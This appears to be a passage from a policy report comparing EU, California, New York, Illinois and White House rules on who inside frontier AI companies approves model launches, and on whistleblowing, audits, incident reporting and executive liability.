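Signatories must also keep a record of the key decisions in their risk work and be ready to show it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI has not said publicly who approved Astra's release. The AI Office could ask for the company's record of how it assessed the model, but the Code does not expressly require that record to name the person who made the final decision.

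### The law behind the Code

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign the Code can use its safety chapter to show that they meet the Act's duties on systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). A company that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way.

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on responsibility. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

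The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

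The Commission does not appear to have announced any such fine by early December 2026. It is too early to conclude much from this, because an investigation would probably begin with confidential requests for documents.

The Commission might also find it hard to fine a company just for leaving responsibilities vague. The Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to set out what their managers and staff are responsible for, but it has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. A signatory that ignored Measure 8.1 would lose an easy way to show that it was managing its risks, but the Commission would still have to connect the failure to one of the Act's own duties.

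### California makes companies keep their promises

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its "internal governance practices". The framework must also cover how the company reviews a model's risks when deciding whether to release it or use it extensively in-house, according to the law's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

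The law doesn't specify what those practices should be. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably comply by writing that the chief executive decides after hearing from the safety team.

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company that promises more in its framework has more legal obligations. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework gives a safety officer a veto and the chief executive launches a model over that officer's objection, the company has broken state law as well as its own policy.

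This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can describe their procedures vaguely or keep their stronger promises in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy, so the requirement for the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval may be legally enforceable only to the extent that the compliance framework repeats it. OpenAI's framework for California and the EU refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for its deployment procedures, which might make those procedures enforceable too.

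A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently remove a safety officer's veto, launch a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

The penalty is small next to the value of a launch. In the earlier example of a delay that cost $400 million a week, the company would earn $1 million in about 25 minutes. An early version of the bill set a maximum of $10 million, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, but that was still only about four hours' profit. The embarrassment of an official finding that a company broke its word is probably a stronger deterrent.

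### What California's officials and directors hear

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries cover decisions about internal use that outsiders rarely see, but the office keeps them confidential and has no power under SB 53 to make a company stop using a model.

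The law's reporting channel for employees is more useful to a safety team. A large developer must let staff who work on these risks report a danger anonymously, and must update them every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

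Unlike Anthropic's own channel, this channel lets an employee report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if nobody broke the company's policy. But directors receive reports only quarterly, which is little help if a launch is a week away. An employee who can't wait can go to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the law bans retaliation for doing so. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

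These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill, although outside specialists often test models. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the law overall but called it a step forward for giving employees a secure channel.

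### New York drops the responsible officer

The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to designate senior compliance personnel in their safety protocols, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature dropped that requirement when it replaced the protocol with a published framework much like California's.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle internal governance, which is slightly more demanding than California's wording. Developers must also give the state the names of three contacts, but the main contact's job is to receive inquiries from officials, so a junior lawyer with no say over any model could do it.

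New York also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

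A new state office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks, will administer the law and can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could plausibly use this power to make companies publish who approves their launches, but making them give someone a veto would be much harder to justify as a reporting requirement.

### Illinois sends in an auditor

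In July 2026 Illinois became the first of the three states to require an outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a framework start a year later.

Each large developer must then hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

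The law doesn't separately require a company to appoint a responsible officer, but a company without one would have to explain this to the auditor. The word "empowerment" could matter even more, because a good auditor should report that a head of safety who can't see the original test results has little power. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, so customers and investors could read any such criticism.

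An audit can't replace a veto, because it happens once a year and mainly covers whether the company complied with the law and its own framework. If the framework lets the chief executive reject any advice, the company could easily pass as long as the chief executive followed the prescribed procedure. Illinois also copied California's channel for employee reports, including the quarterly reports to directors.

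### Who starts the clock?

All of these rules set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which raises the question of who has authority inside the company. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Signatories of the EU's Code have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

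Someone has to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. When OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation in June 2026, they advised that there was no need to stop it. If staff at that level also judge whether an event counts as an incident, senior managers may not learn that there was anything to report. A company could prevent this by requiring staff to refer doubtful cases to a named officer within a few hours.

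### The rules compared

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Responsible person | Role for the board | Veto inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with the AI Act | Suggests holders for four jobs | Oversight by a board committee or other independent body | None required |
| California SB 53 | In force | None required | Directors receive employee reports every quarter | Enforceable if the company's framework creates one |
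| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Contacts for officials only | None required | Enforceable if the company's framework creates one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Auditor assesses whether senior staff have enough power | Directors receive employee reports every quarter | Enforceable if the company's framework creates one |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An internal team checks the controls | Independent committee of the board | None required |

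### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

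Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and deployment, empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too. It would also "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the controls, receive reports from staff and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

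The board committee is the accord's most important contribution to this subject, because the three state laws don't require one. Directors would receive reports from the auditor as well as management. But the accord doesn't define "independent" or expressly let the committee delay a launch. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director on it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of its parent nonprofit, so it is unclear whether that committee counts or the company needs another.

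The outside check is also limited. The auditor examines whether controls are "operating as intended", so a weak filter could pass if it blocks the few requests its designers meant it to block. The accord creates no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which lets them influence the tests they will have to pass.

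By early December, officials from the administration's AI task force had met all six companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline suggests that at least some companies had not yet met this part of the accord. Anthropic had already given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. That may satisfy the accord, but people who test models don't necessarily check whether managers acted on the results.

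The accord isn't legally enforceable, although its signatories accepted that governments might later make it law. State law could give it some force before then. California bans large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company could face a penalty for falsely claiming that an independent board committee oversees its safety controls.

### Should executives be personally liable?

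None of these laws penalises an executive for approving a dangerous model. In 2024, California considered a limited form of personal liability in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Opponents warned that engineers could go to prison for misjudging a new technology. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement, but he removed the provision that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

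Supporters of personal liability can point out that shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, and that a $1 million penalty is trivial compared with a launch worth hundreds of millions. An executive who could face prosecution or a ban from the industry has a stronger reason to read the test results and ask what their summary left out.

US food law has worked this way for decades. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rodent-contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. Inspectors had written to Park about the problem, but he had left it to subordinates. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he took part, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He was fined $250, but the case gave other executives a good reason to check that their staff had dealt with a warning. The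 UK's Senior Managers Regime is less strict, since regulators must show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

It is hard to tell how much safer food became as a result, because inspections and lawsuits also put pressure on companies. AI executives would also find it harder than Park did to know what compliance requires. A food warehouse clearly shouldn't have rats, but experts may disagree about whether a filter that misses one attack request in a hundred is good enough.

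Liability could also encourage people to hide problems. AI laws depend on companies to look for dangers and report them. If a test result could help convict the head of safety, they might avoid running the test or have lawyers supervise it to keep the result confidential. US aviation regulators address this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent violations to a confidential system run by NASA. They give up some punishments to learn about mistakes before one causes a crash.

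The case of Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, shows that concealing a breach can lead to a criminal conviction, and that the blame may fall on someone below the chief executive. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers while federal regulators were investigating an earlier breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation. Evidence at the trial indicated that the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had known about the breach, but prosecutors didn't charge him.

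A safety officer at an AI company could fear the same outcome. Someone who can do research elsewhere for similar pay may not want a job that risks prosecution over a model nobody fully understands, especially if the chief executive can overrule them. Delaware's legislature had a similar worry in 1986, when it let companies waive directors' liability for carelessness. The year before, a court had held Trans Union's directors liable. Insurance had also become expensive, and companies feared that capable people would refuse to join boards.

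These objections are strong against punishing executives for honest misjudgements, but much weaker against punishing an executive who knowingly hides a dangerous test result from the board or a regulator, since a competent executive can avoid that crime by telling the truth. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes close to this approach. The regulator, Ofcom, can require an online company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a request for information. If the company then commits an offence by withholding information or giving false answers, prosecutors can charge the manager for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

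An AI law that copied this approach should also cover the chief executive. If it applied only to the safety officer, a chief executive who wanted to conceal a result could leave the officer to sign the report and take the blame.
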